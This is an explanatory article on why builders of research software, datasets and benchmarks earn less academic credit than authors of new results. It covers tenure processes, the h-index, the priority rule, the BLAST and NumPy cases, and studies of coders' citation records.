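# Academic credit and career incentives for building research software and datasets

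## How universities and labs reward research work

Career credit is the recognition that helps a researcher win a job, promotion, permanent post or grant. Universities give most of it for papers that report new results. Research also depends on software, datasets and standard tests, but the people who build these often earn less credit than those who publish papers using them.

The first image of a black hole, released in April 2019, was a new result that depended on reusable software. It came from the Event Horizon Telescope, a collaboration of more than 200 scientists who combine eight radio telescopes into one. Katie Bouman, a member of the collaboration, took up an assistant professorship at Caltech. According to the NumPy project's account, the team processed its data with free libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) for the programming language Python. NumPy handled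 the large arrays of numbers, and Matplotlib drew the final picture.

NumPy's creator, Travis Oliphant, had a harder time in academia. He was an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Brigham Young University from 2001 to 2007, according to PyData's *Travis Oliphant*. In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Travis Oliphant*, he recalled that reviewers told him in 2004 that his papers were coming out, but that he was spending a lot of time on open-source software and should write more papers and grant applications. By then, scientists who used Python were split between two incompatible array libraries, and Oliphant merged them into NumPy despite the reviewers' advice. The first version took four months, and making it usable took about fourteen more. He then applied for tenure. His department split over the case, it went up to the university president, and he was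 told to come back in two years. He left for a company in Texas in 2007. This is his own account, and he adds that business already attracted him, so the tenure decision was not his only reason for leaving.

The US National Science Foundation turned down a five-year grant for NumPy, Matplotlib and three related libraries in the same week that the black hole image was released, according to the applicants. In *grant proposal for core scientific Python projects (rejected)*, Gommers (2019) relayed a fellow applicant's summary of the reasons: the work was not impactful enough, and hiring developers cost too much. Gommers also called rejections a normal part of applying for grants.

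### What builders make

A research artefact is any product of research other than a paper. One kind is research software, the code that people write to do research. Some of it serves a single set of findings, like the scripts physicists used to analyse gravitational waves. Other software serves a specialism, like eht-imaging, which simulates and reconstructs images from linked radio telescopes. Both rely on a more general package, NumPy. The gravitational-wave scripts import it, as the NumPy project's history notes, and eht-imaging uses it for its arrays. By March 2024 NumPy had over 8 million downloads a day, according to the Super Data Science Podcast's *NumPy, SciPy and the Economics of Open-Source, with Dr. Travis Oliphant* (2024). Automated systems account for many downloads of this sort, so the figure is a better indication of dependence on NumPy than of how many people use it.

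A dataset is a collection of data that researchers prepare for others to analyse or to train AI systems on. MNIST, a standard teaching example, consists of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Researchers can make one from MNIST by setting aside 10,000 of the images and scoring every system by the share of those it reads correctly.

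Research software and datasets need maintenance after release to stay correct, documented and usable. This includes fixing bugs, answering users and adapting the code when the software around it changes. Matplotlib has over a million users, and volunteers did most of its maintenance until the project grew too large for that, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's grant description, *Matplotlib*. Its lead developer, Thomas Caswell, is a computational scientist at a US national laboratory. NASA awarded him $1.6 million over five years to develop and maintain Matplotlib and a companion mapping library, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *NASA Funds Open-Source Software Underpinning Scientific Innovation*.

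Alignment infrastructure is the shared software, datasets, benchmarks and computing services that researchers use to study whether AI systems do what people intend. One example is TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining how language models work internally.

### From PhD to tenure

The usual academic path starts with a PhD, several years of research guided by a supervisor, which end in a thesis and are judged by a small committee. Many graduates then take a temporary research job called a postdoc, usually in the group of a professor who does the hiring. The next step is an assistant professorship "on the tenure track", in effect a long trial period. Tenure normally brings promotion to associate professor, and a further review leads to full professor. Universities also employ people outside this path, including research software engineers, who mainly write and maintain software.

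The path to an assistant professorship in computing has become longer. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, report that the share of new assistant professors who had done a postdoc rose from 15% in 2018 to 33% in 2024, while the share who came straight from a PhD fell from 38% to 30%. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* is an annual survey of university departments in the United States and Canada that award computing PhDs. Its chapter on hiring, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, reports that 38% of the new assistant professors for whom departments gave an origin were recent postdocs, 34% came from another university and 17% were new PhDs. Departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships that year and filled 303. Departments in the same survey awarded about 2,200 doctorates, or roughly seven for every post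 filled. Departments also competed for candidates, and the most common reason a search for staff failed was that candidates turned the offer down.

For a first faculty job, a department's search committee typically reads each candidate's curriculum vitae, papers and letters of recommendation, interviews a few people and proposes one to the department and the dean. Tenure involves many more people. Columbia University's arts and sciences departments follow a timetable, *Steps in a Successful Tenure Review*, that runs for about 21 months. It begins in September with a list of the faculty in their sixth year counted toward tenure. Each candidate submits a curriculum vitae, representative written work, and a statement of five to ten pages on research, teaching and future plans. The department votes on whether to go ahead. A dean then vets a list of outside scholars who will write letters and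 a list of researchers they can compare the candidate with. The letters arrive over the spring and summer, and the department votes again in the autumn. After that the case goes through two university committees to the provost (the chief academic officer), who confers with the president, and the trustees give final authorisation.

Most people in this chain work outside the candidate's research area, so they rely on the letters. Amato and colleagues advise departments to ask for about three letters when hiring and four or five for a promotion, because some institutions now demand so many that writing them burdens the whole field. Instructions to the writers vary. The computer science department at the University of Memphis, for example, asks them to comment on the originality, depth, importance and impact of the research, and to compare the candidate with others of similar experience.

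Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries and weighted them by each country's number of researchers. Research outputs appear as a criterion in 97% of the policies, teaching in 93%, research funding in 79% and mentoring in 75%. Numerical measures of output are more common than descriptive ones (92% against 77%). The number of publications appears in 61% of the policies. Citations appear in only 27%, which is surprising given how much researchers worry about them. However, Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a criterion appears in a document, and committee members and letter writers can still easily look up a candidate's citations.

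### The h-index

The number they are most likely to find is the h-index, which the physicist Hirsch proposed in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. To calculate it, as *Introducing the H-Index in Telescope Statistics* explains, one ranks the papers from most to least cited and finds the last paper with at least as many citations as its rank. That rank is *h*.

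Take an invented researcher with five papers, the first of which describes a popular software library:

| Rank | Paper | Citations | At least as many citations as the rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software library | 900 | Yes |
| 2 | New result A | 12 | Yes |
| 3 | New result B | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | New result C | 3 | No |
| 5 | New result D | 1 | No |

The h-index is 3, and it would still be 3 if the library became ten times as popular and its paper reached 9,000 citations. One more citation to new result C would raise it to 4.

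Hirsch objected to counting total citations because a few "big hits" can inflate the total, and these may not represent a researcher who was one of many coauthors. His h-index limits their effect, so it also barely reflects the success of a widely used tool. The index can never exceed the number of papers a person has written, so someone who spends six years improving one library and describes it in one paper gains at most one point for the work. Software or data with no paper attached does not count at all. Hirsch expected the index to rise roughly in proportion to the length of a career, which makes it a poor way to compare a new assistant professor with a senior one.

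### Author order and conferences

Nearly all computing papers have several authors, and readers infer who did what from the order of the names, but the conventions differ between neighbouring fields. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) describes three: many specialisms list authors by contribution, theoretical computer science lists them alphabetically, and some fields put the senior author, such as the head of the group, last. Machine-learning papers commonly put the person who did most of the work first and the group leader last.

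Author order alone doesn't show what the people in the middle of the list contributed, which is a problem for those who build research software and datasets. The third of six authors may be the programmer who wrote all the code for the experiments or a colleague who commented on a draft. A short statement of each author's contribution would make this clear, and Amato and colleagues suggest such statements in their promotion guidance for interdisciplinary work.

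Where a paper appears also affects its value. In most sciences the prestigious venues are journals, but in computing they are mainly conferences, which review and publish full papers. Amato and colleagues, in their shorter memo on evaluation, rate conference papers as equal or preferable to journal articles and mention acceptance rates below 20%. One reason for the preference is speed, because conferences have fixed dates and authors can revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere within months, whereas journal review can take longer. In machine learning the leading venues include the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Since 2021 NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

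Committees with members from chemistry or history may not know any of this. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Promotion Guidelines*, the department sends the college tenure committee the memo by Amato and colleagues with each candidate's file. Committees can then use the name of a good conference as a rough shortcut, because it shows that expert reviewers found the claims sound and significant. Amato and colleagues point out in the longer guidance that strong venues publish some unimportant papers and that important papers sometimes appear in weaker venues. Many researchers also post a preprint, a version not yet reviewed, which may collect more citations than the final paper.

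### Company labs and non-profits

Most new computing PhDs take jobs outside the tenure system. The Computing Research Association reports that, of those who earned a US doctorate in the latest survey year and whose jobs were known, 61.7% went into industry and 32.2% into academia. Company labs don't offer tenure. Managers and senior colleagues typically decide on pay and promotion, and they can reward an internal tool because their own teams depend on it, even if no one outside cites it. A company can also reassign the tool's author when priorities change, or keep the work secret, which leaves its author with little to show a university later. Non-profit research groups usually live on grants and donations, so the work they reward depends heavily on what funders will pay for, and a funder can pay directly for a shared tool. Some company and non-profit labs ask outside experts to assess candidates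 for promotion, as universities do, and many of their researchers publish at the same conferences as academics. Amato and colleagues urge universities to accept letters from industry and government researchers in tenure cases.

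## Why a widely used tool earns less credit than a new result

### The priority rule

By an old convention, which sociologists and economists call the priority rule, scientists credit a finding to whoever published it first. Departments follow this convention when they ask outside experts about the originality of a candidate's research. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who was first mainly because science as an institution prizes originality, and much less because of personal vanity.

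The economists Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, later linked the rule to openness, since researchers who want credit for being first have to make their findings public. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, explained why the reward depends on new results. A university can pay researchers a salary for turning up at the laboratory, giving lectures and supervising students, because it can check whether they do. It can't judge research by the hours spent on it, so the rest of the reward has to depend on results, as assessed by other experts. The results worth rewarding are new ones. David points out that a mine owner pays about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first, but a second paper that repeats exactly what the first one reported is worth far less.

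The philosopher Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, treated the priority rule as a way of spreading researchers across projects to benefit society as much as possible. He showed that it does this especially well when any success after the first adds little benefit. For example, once one team has worked out the structure of a protein, a second team that finds the same structure adds little beyond a useful check.

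Maintenance doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a library's author updates it every year so that it runs on the latest version of Python. The sixth update contains no new finding that anyone would race to publish, but without it the library stops working for everyone who depends on it. That update is about as useful as the fifth. David mentions a similar problem with public databases, for which researchers supply too little of the documentation needed to keep the data accurate and up to date.

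Under the priority rule, someone who writes the first program to do a certain analysis can claim priority for it, just as with a finding, but later upkeep goes unrewarded. Replication, or repeating a study to check its result, has the same problem. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argued that the rule systematically discourages replication, and that Strevens's case for the rule assumes that first findings will hold up.

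Losing a race to publish reduces a team's credit less than the theory might suggest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares winners and losers in structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which lets outsiders see who was working on the same protein. The study covers more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, according to the business school magazine Kellogg Insight (2025). The losing teams received 21% fewer citations. An earlier version of the paper (Hill and Stein, 2023) put the drop in their chance of publishing at only 2.6%. The runner-up therefore usually gets a paper and most of the citations. A maintainer who spends a year fixing bugs usually gets no paper, so the 21% penalty is a poor guide to how much credit maintainers lose.

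### Dividing credit for shared code

Many tools are improved by people who didn't write the original. In *Incentives and Integration In Scientific Software Production*, Howison and Herbsleb (2013) studied how such people get credit, using the example of BLAST, a program biologists use to search databases for DNA and protein sequences similar to their own. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) maintains BLAST. Howison and Herbsleb interviewed eight people who had worked on BLAST or on improved versions of it, and traced four more cases through publications and websites.

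They found that academic credit gave researchers a good reason to write and release improvements to BLAST, but a poor reason to merge them into the main program. Merging matters to users because the NCBI then distributes the improvement and keeps it working. Three outside improvements were merged. Digital (later part of Compaq) and Apple had each made BLAST faster on their own machines to sell more computers. A biologist who preferred an Apple laptop had used a one-hour train commute to adapt BLAST to run on it. All three wanted the NCBI to take over their changes so that they wouldn't have to update a separate version after every new release.

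Five improvements to BLAST by academics stayed outside its main code. Some of these academics would have liked to merge their work, and knew that users preferred the official version, but expected users to keep citing the original BLAST paper if they did. One feared that "improvements would be consumed". One interviewee's ideal was a new paper written with the NCBI team, which everyone would cite from then on. The NCBI team had little reason to agree, since such a paper would draw citations away from its earlier ones.

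Howison and Herbsleb explain this by comparing reputation with money. Companies that sell a joint product can split the revenue however they like, but researchers can't split a reputation that way because it depends on what other people later choose to cite and praise. A paper's author list is also fixed, so someone who improves the program five years later cannot join it. Open-source projects often record who wrote each change, which helps programmers who want a reputation among other programmers, but BLAST's core staff entered outside code under their own usernames. Even a perfect record would have been of limited use to the academics, who told Howison and Herbsleb that they had to make their case for promotion with papers and citations.

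This is a small study, and its evidence is weakest on the academic side. Howison and Herbsleb interviewed the developers of only two of the five improvements that stayed separate, and inferred the motives behind the other three from the fact that their developers had published papers. One of the two interviewed went on to sell commercial licences for his version. The companies could also assign engineers to help the NCBI merge their code, which few academics can do. Howison and Herbsleb considered whether the academic code was too specialised or too hard to merge. Specialisation is an unlikely explanation, because one of the rejected versions introduced searches that allow for gaps in a sequence, a feature so generally useful that the NCBI later wrote its own. Their evidence on difficulty is a single version, GPU-BLAST, which should have been the easiest to merge because it used the NCBI's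 tidier rewritten code. But its developers had published it only in 2010, so the NCBI had not had long to adopt it.

Users are worse off when versions stay separate. Their authors tended to maintain them for a short time and then stop without announcing it, and by the time of the study the download links for two of the older versions no longer worked.

Some people who write code for a study aren't listed as authors. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked papers to the public repositories (online project folders) that hold their code, and matched the authors to the accounts that had contributed. In 28.6% of the papers they analysed, at least one code contributor was not an author. Some of these people may have fixed only a line or two, and some may be authors whom the matching software failed to recognise, so the share of papers that left out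 a major contributor is probably much lower.

### Waiting for users

A paper reporting a new result can help its author as soon as a good conference accepts it, because committees take the venue as a sign of quality. A tool earns most of its credit later, through use. Its author has to write it and make it usable by strangers. Those strangers must then hear about it, use it in their research and publish before it is cited.

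An assistant professor who starts a library on the first day of the job might need eighteen months to make it usable, about as long as NumPy took. If the first users then take a year to adopt it and finish a study, and another year to publish, the first citations will appear halfway through the fourth year. Both one-year figures are guesses. At a university with a timetable like Columbia's, the outside experts write their letters about two years after that. If the library takes three years to build instead, they will see only a few months of citations.

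A popular tool can also take up much of its author's time well before it brings any credit. The Carpentries' *Rewarding Software Sharing by Mapping Scientific Software*, a post by a member of a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how users respond after a scientist puts code online. They ask about assumptions the scientist never wrote down, report bugs and request features. The post warns that tenure committees and grant reviewers may care more about papers than about tests written or users supported.

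New results can be slow to win recognition too. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* (Vale and Hyman, 2016) distinguishes disclosure, when a scientist makes a finding public, from validation, when colleagues decide that it is correct and interesting. Validation can take any length of time, and the most novel discoveries often wait longest for it. It is also the step that leads to jobs and grants. A scientist whose discovery is slow to be recognized can work on the next paper while waiting, but a tool developer has users to support.

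Methods can keep gaining citations for decades. In 1996 three physicists published a fast approximation for calculating how electrons interact in a material, which many simulation programs now use. *Science's Golden Oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) reports that a quarter of all citations to that paper had come in the previous two years, far too late to help a tenure case.

### What a tool adds to the h-index

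The way committees count citations also works against a single successful tool. Suppose a researcher has ten papers with at least 12 citations each, and so an h-index of 10. The researcher has time either to write two more papers on new results or to build a tool and describe it in one software paper. Other researchers use the tool in 400 papers, and 40% of those cite the software paper, which gives it 160 citations. These figures and the variations in the table are invented, and all of them assume that the older papers gain no citations.

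| What the researcher adds | New citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|
| Two new results with 30 citations each | 60 | 12 |
| Two new results, one with 30 citations and one with 5 | 35 | 11 |
| Two new results with 8 citations each | 16 | 10 |
| One software paper that 3% of the 400 papers cite | 12 | 11 |
| One software paper that 40% cite | 160 | 11 |
| One software paper that all of them cite | 400 | 11 |
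| Two software papers with 80 citations each | 160 | 12 |

The two new results bring in 60 citations and raise the index to 12, while the tool brings in 160 but raises it only to 11. Even if every user cited the software paper, the index would stay at 11, because one paper can add only one point. The tool raises the index more than the new results only if each result gets fewer than 11 citations. The two options raise it equally if just one result gets that few, or if the researcher publishes a second software paper, perhaps for a major new version, and the citations split between the two papers.

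A committee that looked at total citations would instead favor the tool, as long as more than 60 of the 400 papers (15%) cite it. If the committee only counted papers, it would favor the two new results by two to one, regardless of citations.

One h-index point can matter at this stage of a career. Hirsch suggested, with a wide margin of error, that an h-index of about 10 to 12 might be typical for physicists getting tenure at major research universities. Two new results would move the researcher in the example from 10 to 12, while the tool would move them to 11.

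Hirsch also gave a simple model that shows the effect over several years. Suppose a researcher publishes *p* papers a year and each paper gains *c* citations in every later year. After *n* years, a paper from year *y* has *c*(*n* − *y*) citations, and the researcher had published *py* papers by the end of that year. The h-index is the point at which these two numbers are equal. Solving for it gives

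*h* = *cn* / (1 + *c*/*p*)

Of two hypothetical researchers, one publishes two papers a year that each gain 8 citations a year, and the other publishes one paper a year that gains 16. After six years they have the same total number of citations, but the formula gives the first an h-index of about 9.6 and the second about 5.6. With only six papers, the second researcher could not get above 6, however many citations the papers gained. Building and maintaining a tool that many people use often means publishing fewer papers with more citations each, which is the pattern that the h-index rewards least. Brown and colleagues found that authors who more often contribute code have lower h-indices.

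### Highly cited software papers

Some papers about tools have more citations than almost any new result. Howison and Herbsleb note that by 2003 the original BLAST paper was the third most cited paper of all time. Temple University's *Temple genomics software article hits top 100 most cited scientific works* (2025) reports a similar success for a program developed there. For Van Noorden's article, three specialists in citation data examined the reference lists of papers published in 2023, and scientific software was among the subjects that dominated those lists. The ninth most cited work was a 1996 paper on an efficient way to compute the energy of materials, with more than 10,000 citations that year.

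These cases show that researchers do sometimes give credit for tools, and that a tool can overcome the delay if its author is able to wait. But they are a poor guide to the typical tool, because a list of the most cited papers leaves out tools that people use without citing. Kieron Burke, one of the three physicists behind the 1996 approximation, doubts that many people who cite the paper have read it. He thinks his field got into the habit of citing such methods partly because there are several rival approximations, and researchers need to say which one they used. Other fields have no such habit. For the Carpentries post, the Carnegie Mellon researcher checked ten papers that all used FFTW, a standard library for a common calculation in signal processing. Only one mentioned it, and only because the details of the algorithm mattered to that study.

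However many citations a paper receives, the credit goes to the people on its author list. This worried the academics who improved BLAST, and the fame of the original paper made their position worse. As Brown and colleagues recall, Merton used the term "Matthew effect" for the general pattern in which well-known scientists get more attention than others for work of similar value. A team can share the credit more widely by publishing again, as the NCBI staff did in 2009 when they rewrote BLAST from scratch, but small fixes and years of answering questions rarely make a publishable paper.

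Even the most famous tool's paper can add only one point to a researcher's h-index. Hirsch acknowledged that his index undervalues someone with a few extraordinarily highly cited papers, and warned against relying on any single number in a tenure decision. A committee that looks at each paper's citations will easily notice a tool like BLAST, but it will have more trouble noticing a library like FFTW, because users so rarely cite it.

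### Tools without a new idea

One could also argue that tools deserve the lesser credit they get. If a library implements a method that someone else invented, the inventor already has the credit for the idea. Giving the library's author as much prestige as the inventor might draw talented people away from unsolved problems. On this view, useful work without a new idea deserves good pay but not tenure as a researcher.

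David's account of research pay supports this argument. Universities reward discovery with prestige because they cannot judge a discoverer's effort directly. They can judge a maintainer's effort much more easily, by checking whether bugs get fixed and users get answers, so an ordinary salary should be enough. BLAST is already maintained this way. Most of the NCBI staff who do this work have PhDs in mathematics, computer science or biology, and they moved from research careers into software work as a service to science.

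This is a good answer to the complaint that maintenance has no "first", but only if somebody creates the salaried jobs. Assistant professors who maintain a library in their spare time get neither the salary nor the prestige. The argument also doesn't justify the other disadvantages, which affect tools whether or not they contain new ideas. The academic who first made BLAST search for sequences with gaps wrote an important new feature, but his code stayed outside the main program. A software paper adds at most one point to the h-index however original the software is, and its citations take just as long to arrive.

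Strevens argues that the priority rule, which credits whoever reaches a result first, works well only if later successes add little benefit. A later tool can add a great deal, so his argument does not support a strict test of novelty for tools. NumPy, for example, came after two incompatible array libraries for Python and replaced them with a common one that other programmers could build on.

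## Estimating what building costs a career

A widely used library may add only one point to its author's h-index, but this does not show how much builders lose in practice. Brown and colleagues made the largest attempt to measure the loss, and found that researchers who often write code have much lower h-indices than those who never do. The differences are large enough to discourage a young researcher from building anything. However, much of the gap probably exists because researchers who write code tend to be earlier in their careers.

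### Linking papers to code

Brown and colleagues began with papers that link to code on GitHub, where most researchers host their software. The papers came from the journals of the Public Library of Science, two journals for software papers, and Papers with Code, a website that paired machine-learning papers with their code. After dropping papers with several repositories and repositories with several papers, they had 138,596 paper-repository pairs. Papers with Code supplied 94% of these, so the results mostly describe machine learning and nearby fields.

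Brown and colleagues then had to work out which authors had written code. An account called "jdoe" may not belong to the author Jane Doe, and many accounts show no full name. Two people therefore labelled 2,999 pairs of authors and accounts by hand, and most of these pairs were used to train a language model to match the remaining authors and accounts. On the pairs held back for testing, 94% of the model's matches were right, and it found 95% of the true ones. But all these pairs came from a single software journal. On 20 papers from Papers with Code, the model found only 81% of the true matches. It also did worse with names that weren't English. Because the model missed some matches, the study counted some people who did write code as "non-coders".

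To study who codes and how many citations papers get, Brown and colleagues narrowed the set to 19,900 pairs. They kept papers with 3 to 11 authors and at least one citation, and dropped any whose code changed more than 90 days after publication. The last rule keeps later contributors from being mistaken for people left off the author list, but it also removes most tools that anyone maintained. Of the 2,891 software papers in the larger set, only 200 passed all the filters.

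In this narrower set, 69.8% of first authors contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. First authors in machine learning are often students or postdocs, so the people writing the code are mostly junior.

### The h-index gap

For the h-index, Brown and colleagues used a different sample of 53,681 authors, each with at least three papers in their data. They grouped them by the share of their papers they had written code for and compared h-indices, controlling for number of publications. Authors who had coded for some but fewer than half of their papers had an h-index 27.3% lower than those who had never coded. The h-index was 53.5% lower for those who had coded for at least half but not all of their papers, and 62.1% lower for those who had coded for every paper.

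The comparison does not control for career length, and old papers keep collecting citations. Holding the number of publications equal only partly corrects for this. For example, suppose two researchers have 20 papers each, and every paper gains four citations a year. One published four papers a year for five years, and the other published one a year for twenty years. Hirsch's formula gives them h-indices of 10 and 16. Career length alone makes the first researcher's h-index 38% lower, a bigger gap than the one for occasional coders.

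The control for publications is also weak. The published coefficients imply an h-index of about 24 for someone who never codes and has no publications, when it would have to be zero. The estimated effect of each extra paper rounds to zero, so 40 more papers raise the predicted h-index by 22% at most. A student with 10 papers and a professor with 50 therefore get similar predictions. Their real h-indices differ far more, and because students write more of the code, the model can attribute much of the remaining difference to coding.

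Even the coding groups partly reflect age. A student with three papers can easily have coded for all of them, but a professor with thirty would have had to keep programming for every project to count as someone who always codes. Someone who programmed as a student and now runs a group is classed as an occasional coder. Among authors who always coded, 79% were usually first authors, compared with 7% of those who never coded.

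Brown and colleagues also ran a version of the model that accounts for each author's usual position in author lists, a rough guide to seniority. The table gives the differences in h-index relative to that of authors in the same position who never coded. The percentages come from the model's rounded coefficients, so a few differ slightly from those in the paper's text.

| Usual author position | Coded for under half of papers | Coded for at least half | Coded for all |
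|---|---|---|---|
| All positions together | 27% lower | 53% lower | 62% lower |
| First | 17% higher | 5% lower (not significant) | 20% lower |
| Middle | 27% lower | 49% lower | 52% lower |
| Last | 14% lower | 34% lower | 45% lower |

Among people who are usually first authors, the h-index gap between coders and non-coders mostly disappears. Occasional coders have a higher h-index than non-coders, perhaps because they have been publishing for longer. Those who code for most of their papers don't differ significantly from non-coders, and the gap for constant coders falls from 62% to 20%.

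The gaps for middle and last authors remain large, but seniority varies a lot within these groups too. Middle authors include students and senior collaborators. Only 186 people were usually last authors and always coded, and a group leader who still writes code for every paper may well have a new or small group. A model that included the year of each author's first publication would directly test whether seniority explains the gaps.

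The study could understate the cost of building in one respect. Suppose someone who would have written 20 papers builds a library and writes only 12. The model compares this person with others who wrote 12 papers, so the eight missing papers don't count as a loss. For most builders, unwritten papers are probably the main cost.

The study also includes few tool specialists, with only 378 of its 53,681 authors mainly publishing software papers. Brown and colleagues left out the authors with the highest and lowest 3% of h-indices, which could exclude the creators of the most successful tools. Among authors who always coded, the coefficients imply that those who mainly published software papers had an h-index about 50% higher than those who mainly published ordinary research articles. That comparison rests on just 128 software authors, who may have higher h-indices simply because they are older.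 Still, it is a reason not to treat the 62% figure as the career penalty for building a tool.

### Coders missing from author lists

The finding that 28.6% of papers had a code contributor who was not an author needs a similar correction. Brown and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 of these contributors by hand, using their online profiles and personal websites. Only 78 (39%) were clearly not authors. Another 61 appeared to be authors whom the model had missed, often because they used a different name on GitHub. The remaining 61 had profiles with too little information to tell. Thirty of those owned the repository, so many were probably the paper's main programmers.

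If each affected paper had one unmatched contributor, and the sample is typical, the share of papers that left a coder off the author list falls from 28.6% to about 11%. Counting every unclear case as a non-author raises it to about 20%. The real share may be slightly higher than these estimates, because affected papers had 1.6 unmatched contributors on average. Brown and colleagues consider the sample too small to generalise from, so these estimates are rough.

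The median clear non-author made only 2.9% of the commits (saved changes to the code), and only a quarter made more than about 11%. This suggests that roughly 3% of papers left out a clear non-author who made more than a tenth of the commits. Including the unclear cases would raise that share somewhat. GitHub records also omit anyone whose code a colleague uploaded, which Brown and colleagues suspect affects junior researchers and staff most.

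### What people who write software report

Surveys can include direct questions about careers, but the answers mostly reflect what people believe. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software in the United States* (Carver, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is based on questions sent in 2018 to about 73,000 holders of large federal research grants and to mailing lists for software developers. About 1,100 people responded, mostly professors.

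Only 21% of those who used research software, or both used and wrote it, thought that people whose main job is writing it had opportunities to advance, compared with 42% of those who only wrote it. The low figure therefore comes mainly from professors, many of whom were judging other people's prospects. Only 57 developers answered this question, and anyone who had already left research for lack of prospects was unlikely to be among them. About a quarter of men saw opportunities, compared with 16% of women.

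In a survey by Carver and colleagues, about half of the respondents said their institution considered software in performance reviews or promotion cases, and many others said it depended. Where software did count, it tended to count for little. The respondents were volunteers, so these percentages may not hold for American researchers in general.

A more recent survey shows why people build software anyway. In *A system-wide snapshot*, Scarlett, Curty and colleagues (2026) surveyed students, academics and other staff at the University of California in spring 2025. Of the 233 who had already contributed to open-source projects, 85% did so to improve the tools in their field and 69% to adapt tools to their own needs. Of the 28 people who wrote in other reasons, only three mentioned their careers.

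The most common difficulty Scarlett and colleagues found was a lack of time, especially for writing documentation. Of the academics with open-source experience, 49% chose "part of my job" as a reason for contributing, so many of the rest probably fit the work around their official duties. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth, which probably attracted people who already cared about open source.

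The UK Reproducibility Network's *Open Research Programme Survey 2025 Report* covers open research, which includes sharing code and data. Respondents also gave time, along with guidance and infrastructure, a higher priority than recognition in hiring and promotion. This is some evidence that career credit isn't the only problem, although a department that valued the work more would probably also give people more time for it. The international surveys of research software engineers compiled in *The research software engineering (RSE) survey dataset (2016–2022)* (Kijewska, Packer and Hettrick, 2026) are more relevant to how people choose a post.

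### Data work in AI

People who prepare data for AI systems describe a similar imbalance. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people applying AI in areas such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees saw building models as the way to gain prestige and move up. Papers about models earned citations, which helped people compete for AI jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were harder to track, so they were rewarded less.

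This neglect led to "data cascades", in which a problem with the data caused further problems later. Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one. For example, some developers used very clean images to train systems to detect eye disease, and the systems failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them. Often the damage appeared only after the system was in use, by which time a manager might already have rewarded the people who built the model.

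The interviews explain how data work can go unrewarded, but they can't be used to estimate how much it harms a career. Sambasivan and colleagues didn't compare the later jobs of people who worked on data with those of people who worked on models. Only nine of the interviewees worked in academia, and many were collecting data for their own product, which brings different rewards from publishing a dataset for others to use. Conditions also varied between countries. Conflicting rewards, such as those between developers and the partners who collected their data, had caused cascades for 8 of the 14 interviewees working in East and West Africa, but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. The interviews took place in 2020, before NeurIPS gave datasets and benchmarks their own track.

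### Citations for sharing data and code

Papers that share their data tend to get more citations. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports that papers with open data get 32% more citations, after controlling for other differences. It also finds an advantage for papers with open code. Estimates of the advantage for sharing data vary by field and method. The same paper cites a 2007 study by Piwowar and colleagues, who found a 69% advantage for sharing one widely reused type of genetic data.

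*Open Science in Astrophysics* points out that no outside researcher will ever reanalyse most of the astrophysics datasets in its sample. So unless a few popular datasets account for most of the 32%, the main reason can't be that other researchers reuse the data and cite the article it came from. The paper also finds that free-to-read articles get 26% more citations. One possible explanation for both results is that well-organised or well-funded groups are more likely to share their data and pay for open access, and would attract more citations anyway.

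The evidence on code is thinner, according to *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (2024). One earlier study it describes found that papers gained more citations per month after their authors made the code public. This before-and-after comparison is better than comparing papers by different people, because the authors and topic stay the same. But authors may release code just when they present the paper at a conference or promote it online, which could also bring in citations. Another study found more citations for papers with links to code or other methods, especially if the links still worked, but working links might also be a sign of a careful group, whose papers might be cited more anyway.

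All of these studies count citations to the paper that shares the data or code. They can help an author decide whether to release the scripts behind a finished study. Spending a year on a software library instead of writing another paper means giving up much more, and the studies don't measure that loss.

### Software papers, dataset papers and method papers

Brown and colleagues' coefficients imply that software papers got about a third as many citations as research articles of the same age and with the same number of authors, when each had one coding author. This apparent penalty depends on the 200 software papers left after filters that excluded any tool someone was still changing three months after publication. The tools that people keep using are usually the ones that someone keeps updating. The software papers also came from two specialist journals, while many of the research articles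 were machine-learning papers, which tend to attract a lot of citations.

Brown and colleagues also found that each additional author who writes code goes with about 4.2% more citations for a paper. They report that this association becomes insignificant once they account for field, type of article or open access. But those models let the association differ between groups, and the insignificant figure in each applies to only one group. In the open-access model, that group is the 1,070 papers behind a paywall. For the other 18,830, the coefficients still imply about 5% more citations per coding author. Whatever the right figure, it describes adding a programmer to a team, which is a different decision from building a tool.

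None of these studies compares dataset papers with method papers in machine learning. Brown and colleagues have no category for dataset papers, and they excluded data-only repositories from their citation analysis. Famous examples such as MNIST, which has been a standard teaching dataset for decades, can't replace that comparison because they leave out the datasets that nobody adopted.

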